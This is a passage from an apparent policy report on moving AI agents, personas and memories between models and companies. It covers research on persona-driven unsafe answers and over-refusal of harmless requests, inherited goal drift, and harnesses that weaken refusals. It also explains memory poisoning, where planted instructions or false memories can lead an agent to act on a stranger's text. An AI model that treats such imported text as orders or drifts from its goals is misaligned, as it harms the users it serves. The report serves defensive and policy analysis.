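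Some effects of a persona do carry over from one model to another. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 25 personalities to four open-weight models through written instructions and then sent them harmful requests. The average share of unsafe answers ranged from 17% to 32% across the models, but the personalities that were riskiest on one model tended to be riskiest on the others. An operator could therefore use the old model to identify a dangerous persona, but would have to test the new model to learn how dangerous the persona is there.

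*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers less support for finer predictions. The study measured how details of a persona, such as its tolerance for risk, shifted a model's answers, and how training changed those shifts. In 40 of 42 transfers, a pattern borrowed from another model gave worse predictions than scaling every effect by the same amount. The personas imitated survey respondents rather than working agents, and the models were small.

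Refusal counts can also mislead. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that giving a model a persona initially made it more likely both to follow harmful requests and to refuse harmless ones. A new model that refuses more often may just be refusing legitimate requests.

### The harness matters too

Replacing Codex with Claude Code changed the model and the harness together, so even if the researchers had measured Enoch's behaviour before and after, they could not have told which change caused any difference. Research on other agents suggests that both matter. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) examined 27,803 runs involving 80 models and 50 harnesses, and found stable patterns attributable to the model after controlling for the task and the harness. When Wei and colleagues moved Claude Sonnet 4.6 from OpenClaw to a smaller harness, Nanobot, the attack success rate rose from 40%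 to 48.6%.

A harness can also weaken a model's refusals, or make harm worse without changing them. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) reports that Claude models often refused harmful tasks when they operated a computer directly. Agents built on separate frameworks generally went ahead with about 95% or more of the tasks, however carefully the developer had trained the underlying model. In *ANCHOR* (2026), models refused nothing in either of two harnesses, but several scored higher for catastrophic risk in OpenClaw than in the other. GLM-4.5, for example, scored 71.0 in OpenClaw, compared with 60.7.

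A model provider could therefore say, sometimes correctly, that its model would have refused in a different harness, and the harness developer could reply that a different model would have behaved better in the same harness. After the move, Anthropic supplied both Enoch's model and its harness, so that argument would take place inside one company.

### What the old model leaves behind

The previous model can keep influencing an agent through the records it wrote. *New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having one model begin a series of related shopping, travel or research tasks, then giving its full record to another model to continue. In the shopping tasks, a large Qwen model that took over from a small one mentioned budgets and verification much less than usual, almost as rarely as the small model did. When the small model took over from the large one,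 it picked up some of the large model's careful habits.

Choi and colleagues checked whether the predecessor's mistakes explained the pattern by comparing only cases in which the earlier tasks had the same successes and failures, and the pattern remained. Summarising the old record reduced the copying of habits, but its effect on scores depended on which model took over. The large model's average score after taking over from the small one rose from 23.7% to 29.9%, but the small model's score after taking over from the large one fell from 28.6% to 14.7%.

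Goals can drift in a similar way. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents told to maximise profit in a simulated stock market while messages urged them to favour low emissions. Newer models kept to the goal on their own, but several abandoned it, at least partly, when they took over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted. Only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across the tests. An operator who upgrades to a safer model may therefore get less safety than the new model's own test results suggest.

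Long-lived agents usually keep notes instead of full transcripts, and a model's accuracy can depend on which model wrote the notes. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026), two small models wrote notes on 48 invented histories and then read each other's. Switching to the other model's notes changed one model's accuracy by about 10 percentage points and the other's by about 13 points in the opposite direction. Facts stored in a fixed format moved with almost no change, which supports using shared memory formats.

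Most errors with notes arose because the model that wrote them had left something out. Repairs that used only the notes never reached the target of 90% of the new model's performance with its own notes. Repairs that had the original history reached it in 34 of 48 cases in one direction. An operator who deletes the old logs after a migration therefore loses the best way to repair the agent's memory, as well as evidence that an injured person may need.

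### Responsibility when the name stays the same

The operator is the natural party to hold accountable if a planned swap changes the agent's safety, because it can test the agent on the new model before giving it real work. Kang and colleagues recommend running the agent's own files on the new model under realistic pressure and judging what it does. As *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) explains, an agent's account of itself can stay the same while its behavior drifts.

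Requiring such testing is reasonable for a bank but a heavy burden for a hobbyist. The requirement is also harder to meet when the agent switches models automatically, as Hermes Agent can, because nobody may be watching. An operator who names a backup model could test it in advance, or stop the agent from making payments while it runs on the backup. Whether the law treats such a switch as a modification of the system is a separate question.

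The new provider has a narrower responsibility. It trained the model, knows its general weaknesses and controls what it refuses, so it can fairly be held accountable for those. But it had no part in the agent's good record on a competitor's model, and it sees the persona and memories only when the operator starts sending them. The agent may have picked up bad habits from the former provider's model, but by Reed and colleagues' test of knowledge and control, that provider is a weak candidate for blame unless it knew of a problem before the agent moved.

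Outsiders who deal with the agent are the least able to notice the change. A supplier who has exchanged invoices with it for six months has learned how it behaves on one model, and has no sign that this experience is out of date. The operator could tell outsiders about the swap and keep a dated record of which model produced each action. Enoch's six conditions require neither notice to outsiders nor a test of safety behaviour, so an agent could meet all six and still be easier to trick into paying a fraudster after the swap.

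## Memory import into Claude and Gemini

Most people who move an AI's memory copy text from one chatbot and paste it into another without ever opening a persona file, using import features that Anthropic and Google launched in early 2026. When Enoch moved, its developers compared digital fingerprints to confirm that the memory had arrived unchanged. A chatbot import has no equivalent check, because the original assistant writes a new description of its stored memory and the receiving assistant selects what to keep.

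### How the imports work

According to Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude*, the user starts the import in Claude's settings and copies a ready-made prompt into the old assistant. The prompt asks for every stored memory and anything else the assistant has learned from past conversations, with each entry's date if available. It requests the user's instructions about tone and behaviour, projects and tools, and personal details including job, location and family. It also tells the assistant to keep the user's own words where possible, leave nothing out and confirm at the end whether the list is complete. The user pastes the answer into Claude, which extracts the key information and saves it as separate entries that the user can review.

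Willison (2026) observed that the feature "is a prompt". The two companies exchange nothing directly, so the old provider does not have to cooperate or know that the user is leaving. 9to5Mac pointed out that the same prompt could move memories between any chatbots with memory.

The quality of the export depends on settings at the old service. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* advises ChatGPT users to check that memory is on, and to wait a few hours if they have just enabled it. It also recommends switching to ChatGPT's Thinking mode for a more thorough summary. Two people with identical histories could therefore export different memories because one skipped an optional step.

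Anthropic designed Claude's memory to focus on work, and warns that Claude may drop imported personal details unrelated to work. The user can add them back by hand. Anthropic also describes imports as experimental and says that they do not always succeed.

Google offers the same copy-and-paste method, along with a way to move whole conversations. According to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, the user downloads a chat archive from the old service and uploads the ZIP file to Gemini, which accepts up to five files a day of up to 5 GB each. The old chats appear in the user's list with a special icon. The user can continue any of them, so a single thread can contain replies from two companies' models, such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Google's *How to transfer your chat history into Gemini* (2026) was still promoting both methods in late November.

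Google requires users of Gemini's memory import tools to be at least 18 and have a personal account, which rules out work, school and supervised accounts. At the launch in March, it also excluded users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom (Sanglaji, 2026, *Make the switch*), although European law gives people a right to take such data to another provider.

### Getting memories out, and into ChatGPT and Meta AI

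Claude users can read their memory in the settings or ask Claude to write it out word for word. They can also request an archive of their data, which Anthropic provides through an emailed link that expires after 24 hours. They cannot load that archive into another personal Claude account.

ChatGPT also lets users download their conversations. The archive can take up to seven days to arrive, according to TechCabal's *4 easy steps to move your ChatGPT memory to Claude*. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes no import tool but says users can ask ChatGPT to remember things, so a newcomer could paste in a list from another assistant and ask ChatGPT to save it. The Data Transfer Initiative found that a post on OpenAI's developer forum about the value of portable memory had attracted no real interest.

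*How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that Meta accepts chat files from other services. It also says most major chatbots let people download their conversations, but does not specify whether Meta's does. In September, the Data Transfer Initiative described the industry's progress as "inconsistent and very incomplete".

### What is lost or distorted

Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, examined the mock-up that Google used to advertise its import feature. The mock-up showed a "User Onboarding Memory Log", whose text described it as a durable synthesis of one person's stored memories. Gaertner objects that such a log records a system's interpretation of what the user meant, more than what the user said.

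*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Zannettou, 2026) gives some evidence of how large that gap is. It analysed 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users. ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without being asked, and 52% contained psychological insights about the user. 84% were directly grounded in what the user had told ChatGPT, which is better than Gaertner's criticism might suggest. Some of the remaining 330 or so entries may be correct inferences, so 16% is not an error rate. The sample was also small and came from one service, and the study measured how memories formed, not what happened when people exported them.

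In a hypothetical case, a woman asks her assistant for low-sugar recipes because her mother has diabetes, and the assistant wrongly records that the woman herself is diabetic. When she moves to Claude, the old assistant includes this error in the list of memories it exports. Claude may save it as a fact about her or drop it because it is unrelated to her job. If she uploads her full archive to Gemini instead, the archive includes the original conversation, where she could find the mistake.

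The export can also omit things without any sign. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's memory summary is a high-level view and may leave out details that are less relevant or unsuitable for a summary. Anthropic tries to address this with a prompt that asks the old assistant whether its list is complete, but the answer comes from the same model that may have left something out.

An import can transfer a user's memories without the user's wishes about them. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option makes it refer to a subject less often but does not delete the original chat. If someone had used the option for a former partner, a chat archive uploaded to Gemini would still contain every conversation about that person, but Google's instructions don't include a way to transfer the request to avoid the subject.

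The table compares the two methods, based on the companies' instructions.

| Item | Pasted memory list | Chat archive uploaded to Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences and standing instructions | The prompt asks for them | Only where they appear in old chats |
| Traits the old assistant inferred | Only if the old assistant lists them | Only where they appear in old chats |
| Full text of conversations | No | Yes |
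| Images and files | No | No |
| Facts about family and friends | The prompt asks about family | Everything the user typed about them |
| Where each memory came from | A date, at most | The original conversation |
| Parental controls and safety flags | No method described | No method described |

Google's *Transfer your history to Gemini* explains that only the text of chats transfers, not images or files. Users can upload files to Gemini separately.

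Importing memory can transfer information about other people without their involvement. Sanglaji gives a sibling's name as an example of information Gemini can learn from an import. The sibling may never have used either chatbot and has no way of knowing about the transfer. The new company's terms then apply to the imported text. Google uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training AI models, although users can delete the chats. OpenAI lets people turn off training on their personal chats, but that choice applies only to OpenAI. Someone who had turned off training there could upload the same conversations to Gemini without realising they needed to make the choice again.

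An import also leaves the original data where it was, so two companies hold the same personal details until the user deletes them from ChatGPT. To remove a fact there, the user may have to delete the saved memory, the chat it came from and any file or connected app that contains it. OpenAI may also keep a log of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

### A tool for choosing what to move

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights nonprofit, released a tool called Selective Memory in autumn 2026. It addresses the all-or-nothing choice people face when moving a chat archive. Someone who wants to transfer years of work discussions may also have to transfer conversations about a health scare and an argument with a relative.

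Tech and Social Cohesion describes a tool for cleaning a chat archive before moving it to a new service. The user downloads the archive from ChatGPT or Claude and opens it in the tool, which uses simple keyword and pattern rules to flag conversations that may be sensitive, such as those about health, money or location. The user then chooses which conversations to keep and what to black out, and saves the cleaned file. The tool runs entirely on the user's device, so no additional company sees the archive during this process.

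Keyword rules will miss a private matter described in unusual words. They also reflect what their writers consider sensitive, and according to the article, religion, ethnicity or attendance at a protest can be more dangerous to reveal in a conflict zone. Anyone can add rules, because the tool is open source. But the user still has to download the complete archive first, and a readable record of everything they have told an AI could endanger them if someone searches their phone at a checkpoint. The tool also requires Python, a programming language many people have never installed, and the user must review conversations one at a time.

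CDT calls it "a demonstration to prompt action from prominent AI companies", and it makes more sense as that than as a product for the general public. It shows that Google or OpenAI could let users choose which memories to transfer on their own import and export pages without much difficulty. For now, it is simpler for people who paste a memory list to read the text and delete lines before importing it.

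### Age, parental controls and records of a crisis

Limits that parents set on one chatbot are unlikely to carry over when their child moves to another. Parents can manage ChatGPT's memory controls on a linked teen account, but those controls belong to the account, and the import methods transfer only text. Neither Anthropic's nor Google's instructions include a way to transfer parental settings or an estimate of the user's age.

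Google doesn't allow memory import for supervised accounts or anyone under 18. The age limit works only if Google has the right age for the account. The imported text might contain clues to the user's age, such as repeated references to homework or a school timetable. A receiving company could use these clues to question an account's stated age, but the import instructions from Anthropic and Google don't describe such a check.

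Records of a crisis are harder to transfer. OpenAI says that ChatGPT makes limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations, that this is separate from personalisation, and that turning off memory does not disable it. When a user asks ChatGPT to list its memories, the list may therefore leave out context that the safety system uses. An uploaded archive would include the text of a conversation about suicide, for example, but there is no documented way to transfer a warning that the old company attached to it. Claude favours work-related memories, so it could drop even a plain statement that the user had been unwell.

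If all of this carried over automatically, a permanent risk label could follow people between companies, even when they changed chatbots to leave a bad period behind. The label could also be wrong or humiliating. CDT's tool flags health conversations so that people can choose to leave them out, but the new assistant may then respond to someone in serious danger without that history. A reasonable compromise would be for the receiving company to run its own safety checks from the first conversation and never treat an import with no warning signs as evidence that the user is safe.

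### Imported memory as untrusted input

Memory poisoning means planting false or harmful information in an AI's memory so that it affects later behaviour. The information can come from someone other than the user. For example, ChatGPT's memory can draw on uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. If a stranger's message led an assistant to record a false preference, the assistant might include it in an export. The user would then give it to the new assistant in a list of facts about themselves. In the bookkeeping example, the false bank details would look like something the firm had said about its own supplier.

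A user could also paste in text they found online, perhaps because someone recommended it as a useful set of memories. The import box cannot distinguish this text from a genuine export.

In its prompt, Anthropic asks for standing instructions such as "always do X" and "never do Y" because these are among the things people most want to keep. Accepting every instruction would let a planted rule through, but removing them all would defeat much of the purpose of importing. The receiving software needs to identify who gave each instruction, which it cannot do from the wording alone.

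Experiments on agents suggest that the danger is real, although none tested these import features. In Wei and colleagues' tests, hidden instructions reached OpenClaw agents while they worked, not through an import, but the results show that a model can treat a stranger's text as an order from its user. The invented memories that Kang and colleagues supplied seem to have helped one model follow the rules, although the persona may have contributed. Other invented memories could presumably make a model behave worse.

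The consequences of a false memory depend on what the assistant can do. In a plain chatbot, it may produce bad advice, which the user has a chance to notice. An agent with access to a bank account could act on it before anyone looks. The two cases are becoming harder to separate. The Data Transfer Initiative's *A turning point for AI portability* describes a tool from Fabric that converts a full ChatGPT archive into context for agents such as OpenClaw. The tool has a security advantage because the agent gets the user's history without access to the user's main accounts. But a chatbot's error from two years ago could then guide an agent that has tools.

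### Defences that record where a memory came from

Provenance makes it possible to trust some memories more than others. ChatGPT can already list, below a reply, the past chats, saved memories, files or e-mails that contributed to it, although OpenAI cautions that the list may be incomplete. A pasted export loses those links. The only provenance Anthropic requests in its prompt is the date, and that date is only what the old assistant reports.

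Gemini keeps more information about uploaded archives. It marks each imported chat, and Google lets users delete every conversation from a particular ZIP file at once, so someone who discovers that an archive was contaminated can remove the whole batch. This may not remove all the false information, because Gemini can use past chats in later answers. By then the user may have had new conversations that repeat it, and those would not carry the import mark.

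A stronger design would label each memory with its original source, the service that exported it and any later edits. The new assistant could use an imported preference about writing style immediately, but ask the user before relying on an imported bank account or medical fact. It could also prevent imported memories from granting permissions, much as He and Yu's Continuity Kernel limits an agent's power to grant itself permissions. Somebody would still have to judge whether a memory is true, because a label can correctly trace a claim to an e-mail on 3 March even if the e-mail was wrong.

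### Who should check an import

The old provider can best identify where a memory came from, because it holds the original conversations and may know which file or message the assistant was reading. It could export this information from its records, which would be more reliable than asking a model to describe them. But it has little commercial reason to help a customer leave, and a mandatory security review would give it an excuse to delay. It also cannot know how much power the new assistant will have, which matters because a memory that is harmless in a chatbot may be dangerous in an agent that pays invoices.

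The receiving company knows this, and it controls what enters its memory system. It can label imported entries, hold back risky ones and require confirmation before an agent acts on them. But it cannot tell whether a plausible statement about a stranger's life is true, and strict screening could mean reading a lot of private text.

Only the user can confirm many of the facts, such as whether it is she or her mother who has diabetes. Current import features rely heavily on the user for this reason, and perhaps also because doing so costs little. But if ChatGPT created 96% of the memories by itself, as in Zannettou's sample, most users would be proofreading a document they did not write and may never have seen. They might spot a wrong job title but are less likely to notice one planted rule among several hundred entries. Zannettou proposes helping users earlier with a framework called Attribution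 Shield, which warns them about sensitive inferences a message could produce and suggests safer wording.

The Data Transfer Initiative recommends in *The path forward for AI personal data portability* (2025) that both companies in a direct transfer vet each other's security, including their privacy policies and how they authenticate users. It also runs a registry for vetting companies that receive personal data. Vetting addresses the lack of trust between services, which Borem and Dusseault (2026) list among the main barriers to moving data in *Dismantling the Barriers to Personal Data Portability*. But when users copy and paste their memories, there is no direct transfer, so neither company vets the other. Vetting the sender also doesn't check the data it sends, so a trustworthy company can pass on a poisoned memory in good faith.

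Reed and colleagues' test of knowledge and control suggests that the old provider should say where each memory came from, the receiving company should limit the effects of unverified memories, and the user should correct personal facts and choose what to share. The receiving company's duty matters most for preventing harm because its limits still work when the old provider sends nothing useful and the user approves the import without reviewing it.

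If harm follows, the user can at least name both companies, which Shambaugh could not do. Proving which one introduced the error is harder, because the old assistant may give a different list if asked again, and Claude stores extracted entries instead of the original text. Anthropic suggests asking the old service for the export as a file so that the user has a copy. Anyone moving important information should keep that file and the full chat archive, because together they could show whether the old assistant wrote a false memory or the new one created it during the import.

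### Whether imperfect portability is worth having

In a June 2026 essay, "Don't Let Perfect be the Enemy of Portable", Kevin Bankston of CDT argues against waiting to offer imports until companies can verify what arrives, though security concerns could reasonably support waiting. According to the Data Transfer Initiative, Bankston thinks companies can do more now, especially to improve imports.

Blocking official imports would not stop people from moving their memories, because the prompt works in any chatbot that will answer it, and would only remove the places where a company can add labels, warnings and a delete button. People also take much greater risks when convenient tools are missing. The Data Transfer Initiative describes users giving OpenClaw access to all their personal files and passwords because they want an assistant that knows them, and calls this "wildly insecure".

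Staying with the same provider also carries risks. A person may want to leave a chatbot because it did badly on safety tests, but Tech and Social Cohesion questions the value of such tests if switching means losing everything the current assistant knows. A company that can keep its customers by holding their history has less reason to fix safety problems. CDT's tool also shows that privacy and portability can improve together.

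The argument is less persuasive for agents that can spend money or delete files. An import that gets 16% of a person's tastes slightly wrong is a nuisance the user can correct over time, but the same error rate in payment instructions would be unacceptable. Companies could offer imports freely but treat imported memories as suggestions, requiring the user to confirm a memory before an agent acts on it in a way that could have serious consequences.

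## Companion personas after a company's sale or a model's retirement

Users start a memory import when they want to leave a provider, but a company can also retire or sell a chatbot that people treat as a friend, partner or confidant. In 2026, Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, went bankrupt and sought a buyer. The same year, OpenAI removed GPT-4o, a model that some users had grown attached to, from ChatGPT.

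### What Character.AI's buyer would get

Character.AI users can create characters with distinct personalities and publish them for others to talk to, so one persona may have many users, each with a separate history. About 12 million people use the service each month, typically for two hours a day, according to a Justice Department filing cited in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026).

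Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October. According to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of other people's claims, as far as the law allows. A buyer on those terms avoids most of the old company's debts, and people with claims against that company generally have to seek payment from the sale proceeds.

Character.ai reported in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won its consumer platform with a bid of over $32 million. The bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The buyer would get the brand, website, apps and AI models, along with users' accounts, characters and chat histories, so that people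 could carry on without interruption. Disney would pay $20 million for other assets, including a non-exclusive licence to some of Character.ai's intellectual property.

As of 5 December, the court had not approved either sale. It had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI expected to complete both sales around 31 December.

### The states' objection

In November, 42 attorneys general opposed the sale of Character.AI's assets. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) counts more than 21 million US accounts on the platform, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports the coalition's argument that state law bars the company from selling users' personal information, particularly sensitive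 chats and chats that people wrote as minors. The coalition asked the court to reject the terms or at least exclude that material.

Character.AI has since met part of this demand. Under the winning deal, accounts of users under 18, and the data associated with them, will not go to Smirks and Pangs. But the exclusion works only if the company knows who is under 18, so the sale could still include the account of a 15-year-old who registered as an adult. The announcement also doesn't cover what a 19-year-old user confided to a character at 15.

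The states also wanted limits on what the buyer could do with adults' data. An earlier coalition of 40 attorneys general had set nine conditions, and Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of them in the 48-page draft contract. Hong reports that the agreement for the $10 million opening bid did not require the buyer to keep existing privacy protections. The final terms may be stricter, and the court can add its own. North Carolina's attorney general says the court has ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale of user data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

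Some characters had promised users more privacy than the company did. The Justice Department filing quotes a chatbot calling itself "a safe, confidential space", although the company's "ambiguous" privacy policy suggested it could sell at least some chats. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, describes a similar promise from a character posing as a therapist. After a sale, users who believed such a promise would find the same character, with the same name and manner, run by a new owner they had not chosen.

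That owner was hard to identify at first. Smirks and Pangs was formed on 13 November, the day before Character.AI selected it as an opening bidder, and Character.AI asked the court to keep the backer's name confidential. The judge insisted on disclosure, and the company identified the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. Shambaugh had no court proceeding to help him find MJ Rathbun's operator.

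### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 and restored it for paying subscribers after protests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it did not reverse the decision. *OpenAI retires GPT-4o model from ChatGPT consumer app* (2026) explains that old conversations stayed open, but GPT-5.2 automatically answered new messages in them.

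OpenAI said that only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o each day. That was about 800,000 people, and the percentage understates demand because only paying users could choose the model and most users did not pay. ARY News' *OpenAI officially retires GPT-4o and legacy models* describes users grieving on Reddit for what some considered a companion.

Their grief is better documented than what they did next, and it is unclear how many rebuilt a companion elsewhere. They had several ways to try:

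- **Staying in ChatGPT** kept their memories and old chats. They could use new settings for warmth and enthusiasm to bring GPT-5.2 closer to the old style.
- **Moving to another assistant** meant importing memories or pasting in a description of the persona. This could carry over a name, a manner of speaking and some shared history.
- **Using OpenAI's developer interface (API)** kept a version of GPT-4o. The user had to supply the persona and memories again, through an app or their own software.
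- **Running an open-weight model at home** put the user in control of everything, but could not bring back GPT-4o, whose weights OpenAI has not released.

A user who rebuilt a companion on GPT-4o through the API could still have to move it again within weeks. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says GPT-4o will remain available in the API. But Context Studios' *Farewell, GPT-4o* gives an end date of 17 February for "chatgpt-4o-latest", the version meant to match the one in ChatGPT. A post on Microsoft Learn reports that Microsoft's cloud service retired two other versions on 31 March.

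### How a sale differs from a user's move

Smirks and Pangs would meet Reed and colleagues' test of knowledge and control, because it would know that it was buying a companion service and would control the models, characters and safety filters. According to Hong, the assets on offer included internal risk scores for users whom Character.AI had flagged. A new owner could use those scores to protect someone in danger, but they also identify vulnerable people.

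When a user moves a companion, the new company receives text but no risk scores. The text may make the relationship obvious, as in "You are Theo, and we have been together for two years", or it may contain only a few preferences about tone, which look like any other customer's settings. Even when the relationship is obvious, software may process the text without any employee seeing it. The old company knows more about the relationship but can no longer intervene.

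### What companion laws require

Twelve US states have passed laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). It lists the laws in New York, California and Hawaii as in force and the other nine as taking effect in 2027, although Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations* (2026) gives 1 October 2026 for Connecticut. All 12 laws require companies to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. All except New York's and Rhode Island's add protections for minors.

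The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), known as SB 243, with the State of New York's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025). Most duties under SB 243 began on 1 January 2026, and those under the New York law began on 5 November 2025.

| Subject | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots covered | Those "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship | Those "designed to simulate" a sustained relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and discussing personal matters |
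| Main exemptions | Bots with no use beyond customer service, productivity, technical assistance or similar work | Business tools, and systems whose main design and marketing purpose is efficiency, research or technical help |
| Who must comply | Anyone who makes a companion platform available to a user in the state | Anyone who operates a companion for a user or provides one |
| Crisis protocol | Prevent suicide and self-harm content, refer users at risk to crisis services and publish the protocol | Make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and refer users to crisis services |
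| Disclosure that it is an AI | Whenever a reasonable person would otherwise be misled | At the start of an interaction, at most once a day, and every three hours in a long one |
| Minors | For known minors, disclose the AI, suggest a break every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexual content | No separate duties |
| Enforcement | Injured people can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |

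California's duties for minors depend on the operator knowing the user's age. If a teenager leaves a service that had worked out their age, the next one can mistake them for an adult. A newer California law, SB 1119, should narrow this gap. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after using ChatGPT, in September 2026. Operators will have to determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors, as Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law*. Operators must also alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, according to Lecher (2026) in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*.

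These laws are relatively easy to apply to a sale. Once Smirks and Pangs makes Character.AI available to Californians, it is the operator and has an operator's duties. The 42 attorneys general also argue that the platform cannot lawfully be sold without the required safeguards. If the court agrees, it can check for those safeguards before the sale, when fixing a gap is easier than compensating someone afterwards.

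### One companion in three places

Suppose a woman in California has a companion named Theo, made up of a one-page persona description and two years of saved memories. Her legal protection depends on where she puts those files.

If she pastes them into a general assistant such as Claude or Gemini, SB 243 probably applies. Coverage depends on what a chatbot is capable of, and the law exempts work tools only if they have no other use. Crowell & Moring's *New Calif Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* concluded that the bill could cover a business chatbot that people can also use for companionship. However, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that coverage may depend on subjective interpretation. The crisis protocol applies to the whole platform, so she would benefit even if the company never learned that Theo was a companion.

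In New York, the company would have a better defence because it could argue that it designed and marketed its assistant for work, and that any simulated relationship came from the user's own instructions. The duty to have a crisis protocol could differ between the two states, though large companies may use the same one everywhere. The defence would be weaker in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, which chose broader wording that covers any bot simulating human conversation.

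If someone uses a companion app that a small firm built on GPT-4o through a developer interface, the firm is the operator. Bass, Berry & Sims point out that SB 243 applies to anyone who makes a covered chatbot available, not just to its developer. The firm therefore needs its own crisis protocol, even if it has three employees and did not help train the model.

The answer is less clear if she connects her own harness to the API. The model provider supplies only replies, and the harness developer supplies only software. Each could say it does not offer a companion chatbot, because the relationship exists only once she combines the two. SB 243 does not settle this. In practice, the model provider has the best chance of helping her in a crisis, because it receives her messages and controls how the model responds.

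If she runs an open-weight model on her own computer, there may be no company that owes her anything. New York's definition of a user excludes the companion's operator, so the law doesn't cover someone who runs Theo for herself. California has no such exclusion, but it would make little sense to require her to publish a crisis protocol for herself. Her only protection may be whatever the model learned in training, which her persona file could weaken. If she set Theo up for her teenage son, she could become the operator, which would be odd because these laws are aimed mainly at companies.

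A move also hides repeated crises, because the new service would treat a user's third crisis as the first. Laws in Colorado, Georgia and Oregon will require additional steps for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis, and Oregon's covers someone who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after the chatbot has referred them to help. Neither SB 243 nor New York's law requires the old service to pass on a warning or the new one to ask about past crises.

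### Continuity and its risks

Users have legitimate reasons to want a companion to continue. GPT-4o's subscribers told OpenAI that they preferred its warmth and needed more time to move creative work elsewhere. Character.AI's sale is itself a good reason to leave, but a user who distrusts the new owner and cannot take a character along must either accept that owner or give up something they may have relied on every day. Losing a companion suddenly could be hardest on people with few other relationships.

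But some of these relationships do harm. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that GPT-4o harmed some users, according to Analytics Insight's *GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 No Longer Available on ChatGPT* (2026). Harrison Dupré describes the case of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide in 2024 after a breakdown closely tied to his relationship with a Character.AI character. In 2025, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with characters. Giella (2026) reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the company later announced better monitoring and help for users who mention self-harm.

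Those safeguards are part of the service, so a 16-year-old who lost access could describe the same character to another chatbot and resume the relationship without that protection. Sharing old transcripts with the new chatbot may make this worse, because a model can pick up habits from another model's record, as Choi and colleagues found in shopping tasks. If the character often discouraged the user from seeing friends, the transcripts would contain many examples for the new model to copy.

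How much harm moves with a persona depends on what caused the harm. The Decoder describes GPT-4o as people-pleasing. That trait belongs to the model, so a persona might lose it on a better one. A user who follows GPT-4o to the API keeps the trait but loses ChatGPT's protections, such as the system OpenAI uses to predict which users are under 18. Retiring a model from a consumer product can therefore push its most attached users towards using it with fewer protections.

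The case for blocking a move is strongest for minors, whose access the old service may have ended for good reason. For adults, a general ban on companion personas would be hard to enforce and would encourage people to run them at home, where these laws have the least effect. A receiving company can instead accept the persona, treat it as a companion if it obviously is one, and let its own safety checks override the imported text. An imported instruction never to mention a helpline would then have no effect when the user is in danger.

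## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and what one lab can stop

On 12 June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same day and without notice to customers. By comparison, OpenAI gave GPT-4o's users two weeks' notice before removing the model from ChatGPT. Two months before the shutdown, Anthropic had stopped letting subscribers use their plans to run OpenClaw and other outside harnesses. In the best-documented cases, the agents kept running on a different model, which suggests that one lab can do little to stop a portable agent.

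### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic had released both versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive security work.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time. It barred all foreign nationals from using the models, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department.

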